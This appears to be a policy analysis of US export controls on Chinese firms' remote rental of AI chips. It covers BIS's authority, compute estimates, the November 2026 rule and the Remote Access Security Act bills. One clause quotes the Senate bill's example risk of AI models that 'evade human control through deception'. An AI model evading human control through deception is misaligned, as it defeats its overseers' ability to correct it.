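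- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for a company headquartered in one of those places
- changing the use or user of chips that a provider already has, so that they train models for such a company
- any support or service by a US person that may assist such training

In each case the license requirement depended on knowledge that the model would serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose or user. If the Malaysian operator knew that its customer was a Beijing retailer training a shopping assistant, it did not need a license under the statement. If the customer had mentioned a contract with a Chinese military intelligence agency, the operator would have needed one. The operator was not a US person, but the control on changes of use applies to the chips, whoever holds them. An American provider renting out chips in Virginia would instead have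 come under the control on US persons.

BIS also told companies that they could not "self-blind", meaning avoid a license requirement by choosing not to find out whether it applied, and it published a list of warning signs. The statement and its accompanying guidance were not regulations, but Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* argues that they set a new standard for what BIS expected companies to investigate. BIS further warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that "could support" such uses, even if the companies had broken no rule. The threat of being listed probably deterred data centers that depend on American chips more than the license requirement did.

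Though described as an update, the statement changed the law only modestly. BIS had already said in 2009 that a provider might need a license if it knowingly helped a weapons program. The statement mainly added that a change in what a provider's chips are used for, and by whom, could count as an in-country transfer. Ordinary commercial training remained outside the controls, even for a frontier model that the Chinese military might adopt later.

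### Could BIS have changed its reading without Congress?

Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, has said that BIS has "no authority to require a license" when foreign companies train models on American chips remotely. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by the think tank IAPS, says only that BIS does not interpret its authority to include cloud services and that the bill would "clarify" the matter. If McCormick is right, only Congress could have closed the gap, but if BIS merely chose a narrow reading, it could have chosen a broader one at any time since 2018.

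BIS's regulations give some support to the broader view. The introduction to part 734, *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, says that the part describes how far BIS has exercised its legal authority, not the limits of that authority. The same part tells companies not to rely on advisory opinions as determinations that an item is subject to the EAR. BIS has also changed the meaning of "export" by regulation before. In 2016 it decided that sending unclassified technology abroad is not an export if the sender encrypts it from end to end and meets some other conditions. The export then happens only when the sender gives someone the password or key, so it depends on access rather than on where the file is. The clause on spacecraft also goes beyond the two kinds of export that the 2018 Act lists.

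Export rules have restricted remote use before. License Exception APP, which covers computers, barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines "either physically or computationally". BIS said in 2009 that this ban applied to cloud providers, except where jobs moved around a pool of machines so that nobody could tell which one a customer was using. The operator of a dedicated H100 cluster can usually tell which machines each customer is using.

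These precedents are weaker than they look. The ban in APP was a condition on exported computers, so it gave BIS no authority over computers that stayed in the United States. The 2016 change narrowed the definition, and an agency needs less authority to stop regulating something than to start. The in-country transfer theory applies only to chips abroad, and it would cover a lot of ordinary computer use. If every new login is a transfer, an internet café in Kuala Lumpur transfers an American computer each time a customer logs in, though hardly any of those transfers would need a license.

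The structure of the Act also favors McCormick. Congress gave the president power over items in general but, for activities, only over what GAO (2026), the congressional audit office, calls "certain high-risk activities of U.S. persons". If renting out computing power already counted as exporting an item, Congress would have had less reason to list the services it wanted to control. BIS had also issued all three opinions before Congress passed the Act, yet Congress adopted a definition of export close to the one BIS was using and did not add remote access.

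The text alone therefore better supports the view that BIS needed Congress to act, at least for chips inside the United States, but a court might not have stopped BIS from acting without it. Moloney (2025) observes that courts have begun to redefine how much authority Congress has delegated to agencies, and worries about what this means for agencies such as BIS that rely on broad statutory terms. But under Changji Esquel, a company suing BIS under the 2018 Act has to point to a clear prohibition, and no provision forbids controls on remote access. A criminal prosecution would have been riskier for the government, because a defendant could have produced letters in which BIS said that the service was not subject to the EAR.

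BIS's rule of November 2026 applies to the chips going into a foreign data center and to later changes in their use, but does not declare that renting a chip counts as exporting it. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old carve-out without entirely overturning BIS's position. However, BIS also made assertions in the rule about the legal status of data centers that had already served Chinese customers remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable", and an operator that BIS penalized on that basis would have good reason to challenge them.

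## How much computing do Chinese firms rent, and what would cutting it off achieve?

Nobody knows how much computing Chinese firms rented before the rule of November 2026. Renting a chip did not count as exporting it, so cloud providers had no general duty to report their Chinese customers. The two main estimates are about 670,000 and 1 million H100-equivalents, while all the AI chips that Chinese companies had made by early 2026 came to roughly 900,000. Early evidence suggests that losing the rented computing would slow Chinese developers, because domestic chipmakers cannot yet replace it. It is less clear whether Washington would have gained more by letting Chinese firms rent under supervision.

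### Counting rented chips

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post for the newsletter The Substrate, calculated upper and lower limits on the amount China rents. The upper limit starts from the research group Epoch AI's figure of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not run clouds left about 16 million. Subtracting the computing set aside for American frontier labs left about 11 million. After sorting through a remaining group of smaller buyers, King concluded that about 9 million were available to rent, though Chinese firms could not have rented nearly all of them.

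The lower limit, 670,000, comes from press reports of actual rentals. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. But the total leaves out any deals that reporters didn't discover, so it seems safer to treat it as a minimum.

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria tries to allow for undiscovered deals by running a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many times from a range of plausible values for each uncertain quantity and tallies the results. The inputs were the possible sizes of clusters that Chinese firms use abroad, taken from tender documents and news reports, and a multiplier for undiscovered access. The median was 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Both estimates rely on journalists' work and probably share many of the same reports, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation. The big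 American cloud providers could narrow the range, but none of the four that ChinaTalk asked would say how much of its computing served Chinese companies.

Zakaria then added the chips China owns: 460,000 H100-equivalents bought legally, 452,000 smuggled and 904,000 made in China, most of them by Huawei. With the rented chips, the total was about 2.8 million, and Zakaria was 90% confident that the true figure was between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

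Nick Corvino's companion article for ChinaTalk arrived at the same total from the demand side, by estimating how much computing China's AI products need:

1. Serving users keeps about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously.
2. Chips in service are busy about 55% of the time, so this work takes about 431,000 of them.
3. Training takes another 128,000, which brings the sum to about 558,000.
4. Only about 20% of China's whole stock is in use at any moment, because the rest is in transit, awaiting installation or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

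The last step multiplies the answer by five, based on a rough guess that 20% of the chips are in use. A share of 30% would lower the total to 1.9 million, and 10% would raise it to 5.6 million. The step also appears to count idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for requests. Dividing only the chips actually at work, about 270,000, by 0.2 would give about 1.4 million. Corvino acknowledged that both articles might contain errors that happened to cancel out. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later summarized the two results as 2.5 to 2.8 million, a much narrower range than either article supports.

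Corvino's demand estimate is too wide to show how much of the total is rented. By Zakaria's count, China owns about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and subtracting that from Corvino's range leaves 0.1 to 3.8 million.

### How much does renting add?

King wrote that 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would increase China's computing by over 60%, and that ChinaTalk's figure of about 1 million would increase it by at least 80%. Each percentage implies a baseline, the amount of computing China has without renting:

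670,000 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.12 million

1,000,000 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 million

King wrote "over" and "at least", so a single baseline of about 1.1 million could fit both. But neither figure is close to Zakaria's count of 1.82 million chips that China owns. On that count, renting adds 56% rather than 80%.

Smuggled chips probably explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about as much as King thinks Chinese firms rent. Its figures also imply that legal purchases and domestic production had given China about 1.2 million, close to both of King's implied baselines.

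| What the baseline includes | Baseline | 670,000 rented adds | 1,026,000 rented adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and domestic chips (Epoch AI) | 1.2 million | 56% | 86% |
| Legal and domestic chips (ChinaTalk) | 1.36 million | 49% | 75% |
| Legal, domestic and smuggled chips (ChinaTalk) | 1.82 million | 37% | 56% |

Smuggled chips are usable even though Nvidia will not service them, so a measure of the computing available to Chinese firms should include them. With smuggled chips included, renting adds between a third and three-fifths on the central estimates, but could add anywhere from 33% to 99% using Zakaria's full range for rented chips. These estimates support the conclusion that renting was a major source of computing for China, on the same scale as domestic production, but they are too uncertain to support any one percentage.

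A 60% increase can also mislead because China's base is small. King projected that China would own less than 5% as much AI computing as the United States in 2026, so adding 60% would still leave it with less than 8% of the US total.

Latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, is a weak basis for Zakaria's doubt that Chinese firms could use the rented chips for large-scale training. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data center, and the customer can wait a few extra milliseconds for the finished model. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have both trained models in Southeast Asia. A bigger obstacle is that the rented chips sit in many separate buildings, which makes it hard to use all of them on one model.

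### The known deals

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has some of the largest known rental arrangements, including a cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk calls this cluster the biggest variable among the dedicated clusters in its simulation. Some smaller sites have confirmed chip counts, but Zakaria had to assume a range for this one, and an error there could noticeably shift the estimate for all of China.

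ByteDance has leased servers with H100s from Aolani Cloud, a Malaysian company, since February 2025, according to *ByteDance's $2.5 billion Malaysia play exposes the limits of AI export controls* (2026). The Wall Street Journal then reported plans for a far bigger cluster, which Particle.news summarized as about 500 systems containing 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Each B200, part of the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the cluster would provide about 90,000 H100-equivalents. Aolani would own and run the machines, though its existing hardware was worth only about $100 million. The plan was probably lawful when the Journal reported it, because a Malaysian company would own the chips and ByteDance was not on BIS's lists of restricted buyers.

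Other Chinese companies have made similar deals. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace article, describes two. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Together with Aolani's planned cluster, these deals come to about 133,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of King's 670,000. The rest must come from other arrangements, some of which, like Oracle's, are of uncertain size.

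In the summer of 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand (China Money Network, *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, 2026). Bloomberg later reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China, where Nvidia is not allowed to sell them. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, 2026). If they are genuine, the deal depended on chips smuggled into China, unlike the rentals in Malaysia or Japan.

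Much of this information comes from journalists because the government had little of its own to publish. In August 2026, BIS was still mapping how Chinese firms rented chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Even less is known about rentals from data centers inside the United States. Tan thinks they probably happen, but that Chinese companies prefer other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home.

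### The case for cutting off access

A ban on selling chips is much less effective if the same buyer can rent them. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years, which is probably most of a chip's useful life. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access "a path of least resistance" around the chip controls. King notes that licenses for the H200 reportedly limited each Chinese customer to 75,000 chips, while no limit applied to renting the more powerful Blackwells.

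Rented chips cannot replace owned ones for every purpose. Tan points out that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions need chips on site. But rented chips in the cloud are enough to train a frontier model or analyze intelligence.

Cutting off rentals would matter because Chinese firms are short of computing. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that shortages are holding back Chinese developers and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing as China's entire AI industry. Chinese firms have customers and money. Chan's (2026) *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in a year to nearly 61 billion yuan ($9 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, and that its capital spending rose 60%. More chips would let companies like Alibaba serve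 more of that demand and run more experiments.

Tan presents the objection that INF Tech's 2,300 chips could fine-tune, or adjust, an existing frontier model but were orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Whether they were too few depends on the model. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model from which it built R1, took 2.788 million chip-hours on chips with the same arithmetic performance as the H100. At the same efficiency, INF Tech's chips could have completed that run in about 20 days, and Aolani's planned cluster could do it in 31 hours.

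Those times leave out failed runs and experiments, and Corvino suspected that DeepSeek had understated how much computing it used. Models have also grown since V3. Still, a firm with modest rented capacity can train a serious model. A cutoff would mainly reduce the number and size of the models Chinese firms can train, and how many people can use them.

Chinese companies' first reactions to the November 2026 rule support this. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had hoped to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Tencent's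 president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China."

The rule did not cause all of the delay. Z.AI first planned to release its model in November and was already late when the rule took effect on November 19, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. That month Z.AI also released a smaller model, with 750 billion parameters, which it says matches models three or four times as large, so better engineering can make up for some of the chips a firm loses. Moonshot's doubled interval is a forecast from unnamed people, and a total cutoff has not happened.

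### The case for letting Chinese firms rent

Supporters of continued access argue that the United States benefits from each rental. Nvidia contends that foreign developers who use American computing become tied to American technology. Before the rule, Tencent intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). That plan suggests Nvidia's claim was partly true. But Chinese companies were preparing alternatives despite their dependence. Alibaba announced a new AI chip of its own in September 2026, when renting was still legal, and Beijing had been pressing technology companies to use Chinese chips for some time.

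Washington can also cut off rented computing, whereas chips sold to China stay there. Tan describes cloud controls as a measure that the government could impose quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, but only once. Using it early would give up later leverage for a small immediate gain. Waiting also has drawbacks, because firms keep any models they train in the meantime, and the threat of a cutoff weakens as Chinese chips improve. Chinese firms may also anticipate a cutoff. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that some were contacting data centers abroad to reserve Nvidia capacity a week before the rule took effect. They feared new restrictions after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the Singapore company Megaspeed, which US officials suspected of smuggling chips.

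BIS keeps some leverage under the November rule because it can still grant licenses and attach conditions to them. Tan thinks closing off rentals could even strengthen Washington's bargaining position on chip sales, because Chinese buyers would have fewer other sources of computing power.

Monitoring is perhaps the best reason to prefer renting to selling. Heim and Egan's comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, points out that providers already measure how much computing each customer uses, because they bill for it. A provider that also verified its customers' identities could notice a very large training run and stop it. A chip seller can do neither once the chip is in China. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* similarly argues that the government chose a blanket ban on chip sales because it could not tell who in China was using the chips, whereas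 a cloud lets it distinguish between users. Renting might also give American intelligence agencies useful information, since US surveillance law lets them collect information on foreigners from American cloud providers.

In practice, hardly anyone monitored these rentals. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or to share what they knew with the government. The surveillance argument also applies best to American providers, but many of the known rentals were from data centers in Malaysia, Japan or Indonesia. Supporters of monitored access were therefore defending a system that did not exist. Their case against a complete cutoff is reasonable, but it does not justify the unmonitored renting that took place until November 2026.

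### Who loses the revenue?

Nvidia earned money from Chinese renters indirectly, by selling chips to the data centers they used, and some American cloud companies rented machines to them directly. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft offered Chinese customers Nvidia servers outside China.

Other buyers seem to want the chips, which would make the loss less serious. After the rule, data centers in Asia began offering American buyers capacity meant for Chinese clients, according to the chief executive of Liquid Compute, a start-up that is building an exchange for rented computing. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports that the company's price index for an hour on a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. The price was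 still 58% higher than a year earlier. The rule does not explain the whole drop, because the price began to fall in October, before the rule. Liquid Compute also has a business interest in drawing attention to surplus capacity.

Data centers in Southeast Asia will probably lose more than American companies will. Lenders delayed a loan extension for one company with a Malaysian data center and many Chinese clients, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Nvidia also suspended server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, though it called the pause temporary.

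China could retaliate, which might hurt Americans more than losing the rentals. After the United States extended export controls to the subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China imposed sweeping limits on rare earth exports, in response to both that move and US tariffs. Tan notes that China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need. The two governments suspended those measures for a year, but Beijing could reimpose its limits.

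### Can Chinese chips fill the gap?

Opponents of a cutoff predict that it will send Chinese money to Huawei, and this has begun to happen. AsiaOne reports that Tencent is considering moving as much as half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba plans to spend more on its chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance on its own chip designs. None of the three had settled on amounts by early December, because they did not know how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

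Chinese chip suppliers cannot yet meet the demand. ChinaTalk estimates 2026 production of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best widely used AI chip, at about 300,000 to 600,000. Each chip equals roughly 0.77 H100-equivalents, so a year's output would be 230,000 to 460,000 H100-equivalents. Replacing 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would take about 870,000 of these chips, on top of those that Chinese buyers already want.

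That calculation still overstates the 910C's performance, because H100-equivalents don't account for memory speed. The 910C's memory delivers 3.2 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for a Blackwell's. Large training runs also need chips to exchange data constantly, and spreading the same work over more and weaker chips increases that traffic until extra chips add little. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* estimates that one B300 can serve as many users as three to five Ascend chips. At that ratio, a firm that lost 10,000 rented B300s would need 30,000 to 50,000 Ascends to serve the same number of users.

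SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about supply. It estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its capacity to them. But a die is only the bare silicon, and a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei has had to get from abroad and which BIS also controls. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers because of the new US rules. Chinese cloud providers' total AI investment is likely to slow, and Alibaba has said that it may lower its long-term target for data centers. The big technology companies would have little reason to cut their plans if SMIC and Chinese memory makers could expand quickly.

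In the longer term, a cutoff could help Chinese chipmakers. They will have richer customers who can no longer count on Nvidia and who will adapt their software to Chinese hardware. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that earlier restrictions had already pushed Chinese developers to look for alternatives to Nvidia. Huang has given the same warning, though he has a financial interest in selling chips. A cutoff might therefore slow Chinese AI for a few years but leave Nvidia with a stronger competitor afterwards. The evidence for the slowdown is better, mainly because it concerns which chips companies can buy now, while the effect on Chinese chipmakers depends on money they have yet to spend.

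### Can other clouds fill it?

If the United States restricted only American cloud providers, Chinese customers could go to foreign ones. Moonshot was reportedly seeking Nvidia capacity from European providers even before the November rule (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). But foreign clouds are a limited substitute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing. Most of the foreign providers that Chinese firms have used also run Nvidia chips, so BIS can restrict those providers when they buy new chips.

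A foreign provider could escape those conditions by switching to Chinese chips. Tan considers this a real risk in Southeast Asia, where the market is growing fast and compliance with US rules costs money. But China has too few chips for its own companies and very few to export. A data center expert who spoke to Yicai Global expects some operators in the region to try Chinese chips eventually, but thinks the technology needs time to mature.

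Chinese firms could also rent from data centers in the United States, and Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage this. The November rule sets conditions on chips in foreign data centers, so it does not stop Chinese firms from renting in the United States.

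## How would Congress extend the Act to remote access?

The Remote Access Security Act would add "remote access" to the transactions that the 2018 Act covers, giving BIS power over rentals wherever the chips are, including in the United States. The House has passed one version of the bill, and four senators have introduced a much narrower one. Under either version, BIS could restrict rentals only after the Secretary of Commerce found that some use of a chip or program was a serious risk and BIS wrote regulations.

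### The bill's course through Congress

The House first passed a Remote Access Security Act by voice vote on September 9, 2024. The bill reached the Senate Banking Committee the next day, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152*, and expired there when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version, H.R. 2683, on April 7, 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0 two days later (FastDemocracy's *Remote Access Security Act*). The full House passed it 369–22 on January 12, 2026, with 39 members not voting (The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*). House leaders had brought it up under a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority, and nobody spoke against it.

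Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced the Senate version, S. 3519, in December 2025 with Republican Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. Both bills went to the Banking Committee and stalled. At the end of July 2026, the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) still described the Senate bill as pending and gave it "a meaningful chance" of becoming law, perhaps as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

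Lawler had already offered the House text in June as an amendment to the defense bill, along with a requirement for a yearly report on how a cyber branch of China's military uses AI (House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026)). Congressional leaders instead agreed to attach three other chip bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the Chip Security Act would require tracking of exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict chip-making equipment.

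The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defense bill on December 8. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the bill contains all three measures and was due before the House Rules Committee the next day, ahead of final votes in both chambers. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that the AI Overwatch portion also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers, and that McCormick supports this language. Congress may therefore enact some control on remote access within weeks while the Remote Access Security Act stays in committee.

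### A new category beside "export"

Both bills add remote access to the exports, reexports and other transactions that the president must control, without changing the definition of "export". They also insert "remote access" into the Act's provisions on licensing, investigations and penalties.

BIS's existing license requirements apply to exports, reexports and transfers, so a login from Shanghai would remain legal until BIS wrote a requirement for remote access. BIS could also keep its advisory opinions, since renting a chip would still not count as exporting it. If Congress had instead redefined "export" to include remote access, many of the existing rules could have applied to cloud services at once, along with license exceptions that BIS wrote for shipments. A separate category gives BIS time to write exceptions suited to customers who rent by the hour, but doesn't require it to write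 any.

Under the bill, the president "shall" control remote access, but both definitions count the use of a chip over a network as remote access only if the Secretary has found that its use is a serious risk. If the Secretary never makes that finding, there is no remote access to control. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, was therefore only partly right when he said during the House debate that the bill "demands that the administration act".

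Some of the Act's limits would also apply to remote access, including its protection for personal communications and publications. Both bills also make it policy to restrict remote access, like exports, only after considering the effect on the economy.

Section 1758 makes agencies consider how a control on an emerging technology would affect its development in the United States. Neither bill amends that section, and BIS would not have to consider similar effects before restricting remote access. The Act's exemption from public comment and most lawsuits would also cover the new controls, because Congress would place them in the same part of the Act. Both bills would require Commerce to tell Congress about planned regulations and their economic effects, but neither mentions research.

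### How the two definitions differ

The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reprints the House text. The Senate text is in U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, organizations and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and companies with a parent based there |
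| User's location | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Items | Anything under the Act's jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Services | Any network connection | IaaS only |
| Secretary's finding | Use of the item "could pose a serious risk" | Use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| State of mind | Negligence or worse | None stated |
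| Duration | Permanent | Ten years |

The House bill could apply to a British engineer in London who logs in to her American employer's own servers in Oregon, because she is a foreign person, the servers are under US jurisdiction, and the bill does not require a cloud provider to be involved. The wording worries universities because the Chinese student in Boston from the earlier example would also be a foreign person using a chip remotely, even if she logged in from an apartment across the street.

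The Senate bill would not cover the engineer, because Britain is not one of the four countries. It would not cover the student either while she stayed in the United States. It could cover her if she went home to Shanghai for the summer and rented an H100 from an American cloud provider. Under the bill, a "foreign person of concern" includes anyone "subject to the jurisdiction" of one of the four governments, but the bill does not explain whether that includes a Chinese citizen living in Germany. The term also includes any entity located in China, so an American carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary could need a license to use rented chips in Texas.

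The House bill is narrower than the Senate bill in its treatment of Chinese-owned US companies. Under the EAR, a company incorporated in the United States is not a foreign person, even if a Chinese company owns it. If American staff at such a subsidiary in California trained a model on chips in Virginia, neither bill would obviously apply. The House bill would not count the staff or the subsidiary as foreign. The Senate bill would count the subsidiary as a foreign person of concern because of its parent, but might not apply because the staff would be logging in from inside the United States.

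#### Items and risks

The House bill covers everything subject to the EAR, including the ordinary goods and software in class EAR99. BIS could restrict remote use of a word processor if it made the necessary finding. The Senate bill covers only items on the Commerce Control List, though that list contains far more than AI chips.

The Secretary's finding is meant to limit the power each bill grants. Under the House bill, the Secretary needs to find only that using an item "could pose" a serious risk, and could base that on a forecast. The Senate bill requires a risk that use of the item has already demonstrated. Its examples are gaining access to tools for offensive cyber operations, conducting surveillance designed to undermine human rights, and training AI models that make weapons of mass destruction much easier to build, automatically find and exploit software flaws in many targets, or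 evade human control through deception.

The Senate wording still leaves the Secretary considerable discretion. The examples follow the words "such as", so they are not a complete list, and the Secretary has to show only a risk, not actual harm. The bill also refers to the use of "the item", not to a particular customer's use of it. One finding about advanced AI chips might therefore support controls on every covered customer, including a company training a shopping assistant. A company could sue if the Secretary made no finding, but a court would probably not reexamine one the Secretary had made.

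#### Liability for customers who hide

The House bill defines remote access as access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Under the bill, this wording does not make criminal convictions easier, because they still require a willful violation.

In civil cases, the House bill's reference to negligence could make it more lenient than the standard FedEx challenged, which requires no knowledge of the violation. Under the House bill, access that involved no negligence would not count as "remote access." The Senate bill mentions no state of mind, so BIS could apply the standard FedEx challenged to cloud providers.

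Whether this would protect a deceived provider depends on whose negligence counts. Suppose a Chinese military supplier rents chips through a shell company in Singapore, using convincing false documents. The provider has taken reasonable care, but the customer is acting knowingly. The bill ties the required state of mind to access "by a foreign person", which suggests that the customer's intent is enough. Freshfields reads the bill as requiring at least negligence about whether remote access is taking place, but does not address whose negligence counts. BIS would have to settle this in its regulations.

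### Which cloud services should the bill cover?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) thinks the Senate bill covers too few services. A company can train a model on a managed platform (PaaS) as well as on bare machines (IaaS). If Congress controlled only IaaS, a Chinese developer could switch from renting bare H100s to renting a platform that runs on the same H100s. A provider could make the switch for its customers by installing training software and selling the package as PaaS.

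IAPS therefore recommends adding PaaS to the Senate definition, including "machine learning as a service" and similar services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. It would keep the Senate's limit to items on the control list, though it also considered covering only AI chips or everything subject to the EAR.

The case for adding PaaS is strong because the amount of computing a customer controls matters more to national security than who installed the software. But the word "operate" in the proposed wording could cover more than IAPS intends. Many companies build products by sending prompts to another company's model through a programming interface. That could be described as operating a model on a managed service, even though the customer doesn't control the chips and couldn't use them to train a new model. Dropping "operate" would avoid this problem, but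 the Act would then not cover a Chinese company that runs its own finished model for millions of users on a rented platform. Congress could instead limit "operate" to models that the customer supplies.

Adding SaaS would be a much larger step. A person using a chatbot reaches an advanced AI chip and an AI model through the same connection, so a bill covering SaaS would, as IAPS warns, give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models. The House bill appears to do this already, since a network connection can carry any kind of service. BIS's current authority over such access is uncertain, and Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not resolve it.

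IAPS suggests that Congress could use the bill to spell out what BIS may and may not do about access to models, so that officials rely less on powers written for other purposes. It does not conclude that Congress should leave SaaS out. Explicit rules would be better than the House bill's wording, which would let BIS control a foreign customer's access to a model under the same general standard as access to a chip, with no threshold for how capable the model must be and no protection for routine use.

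The choice of which services to cover also affects other industries. Chinese chip designers use American design software, some of which is on the control list. If a software company hosts a listed program on its own server and customers use it over the internet (SaaS), the House bill would let BIS restrict that use, but the Senate bill would not.

### Arguments for and against the bill

Supporters mostly argue that export controls should treat renting computing power the same way as buying it. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, Wyden argues that foreign countries should not be able to avoid export bans "just by accessing servers over the internet." Amo made a more partisan case, saying that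 the Trump administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it. The November 2026 rule has since addressed part of that complaint.

Some supporters described a narrower bill than the one the House passed. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican and cosponsor, told members that it covered "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. That is the Senate definition, and parts of his speech closely match McCormick's press release. The House text has no country limit. Some members may have thought the bill applied only to those countries, but a court would start from the text.

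A coalition letter promoted by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, asks Congress to use the bill to restrict companies affiliated with China and make American providers run know-your-customer checks. Neither text requires such checks, although BIS could impose them by regulation. The near-unanimous support for the bill is therefore better evidence that Congress wants to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips than that it wants power over every foreign user.

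Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputes that remote access is a loophole. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, he called it "a feature of the last policy" (Rogelberg 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). In this view, earlier officials knew that Chinese companies could rent chips and chose to allow it. BIS's three advisory opinions support the claim that the policy was deliberate, at least for cloud computing in general. But Huang also said there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, which is close to the supporters' argument. If the two are equivalent, banning one and permitting the other requires some further justification, such as the government's ability to monitor rentals or cut them off.

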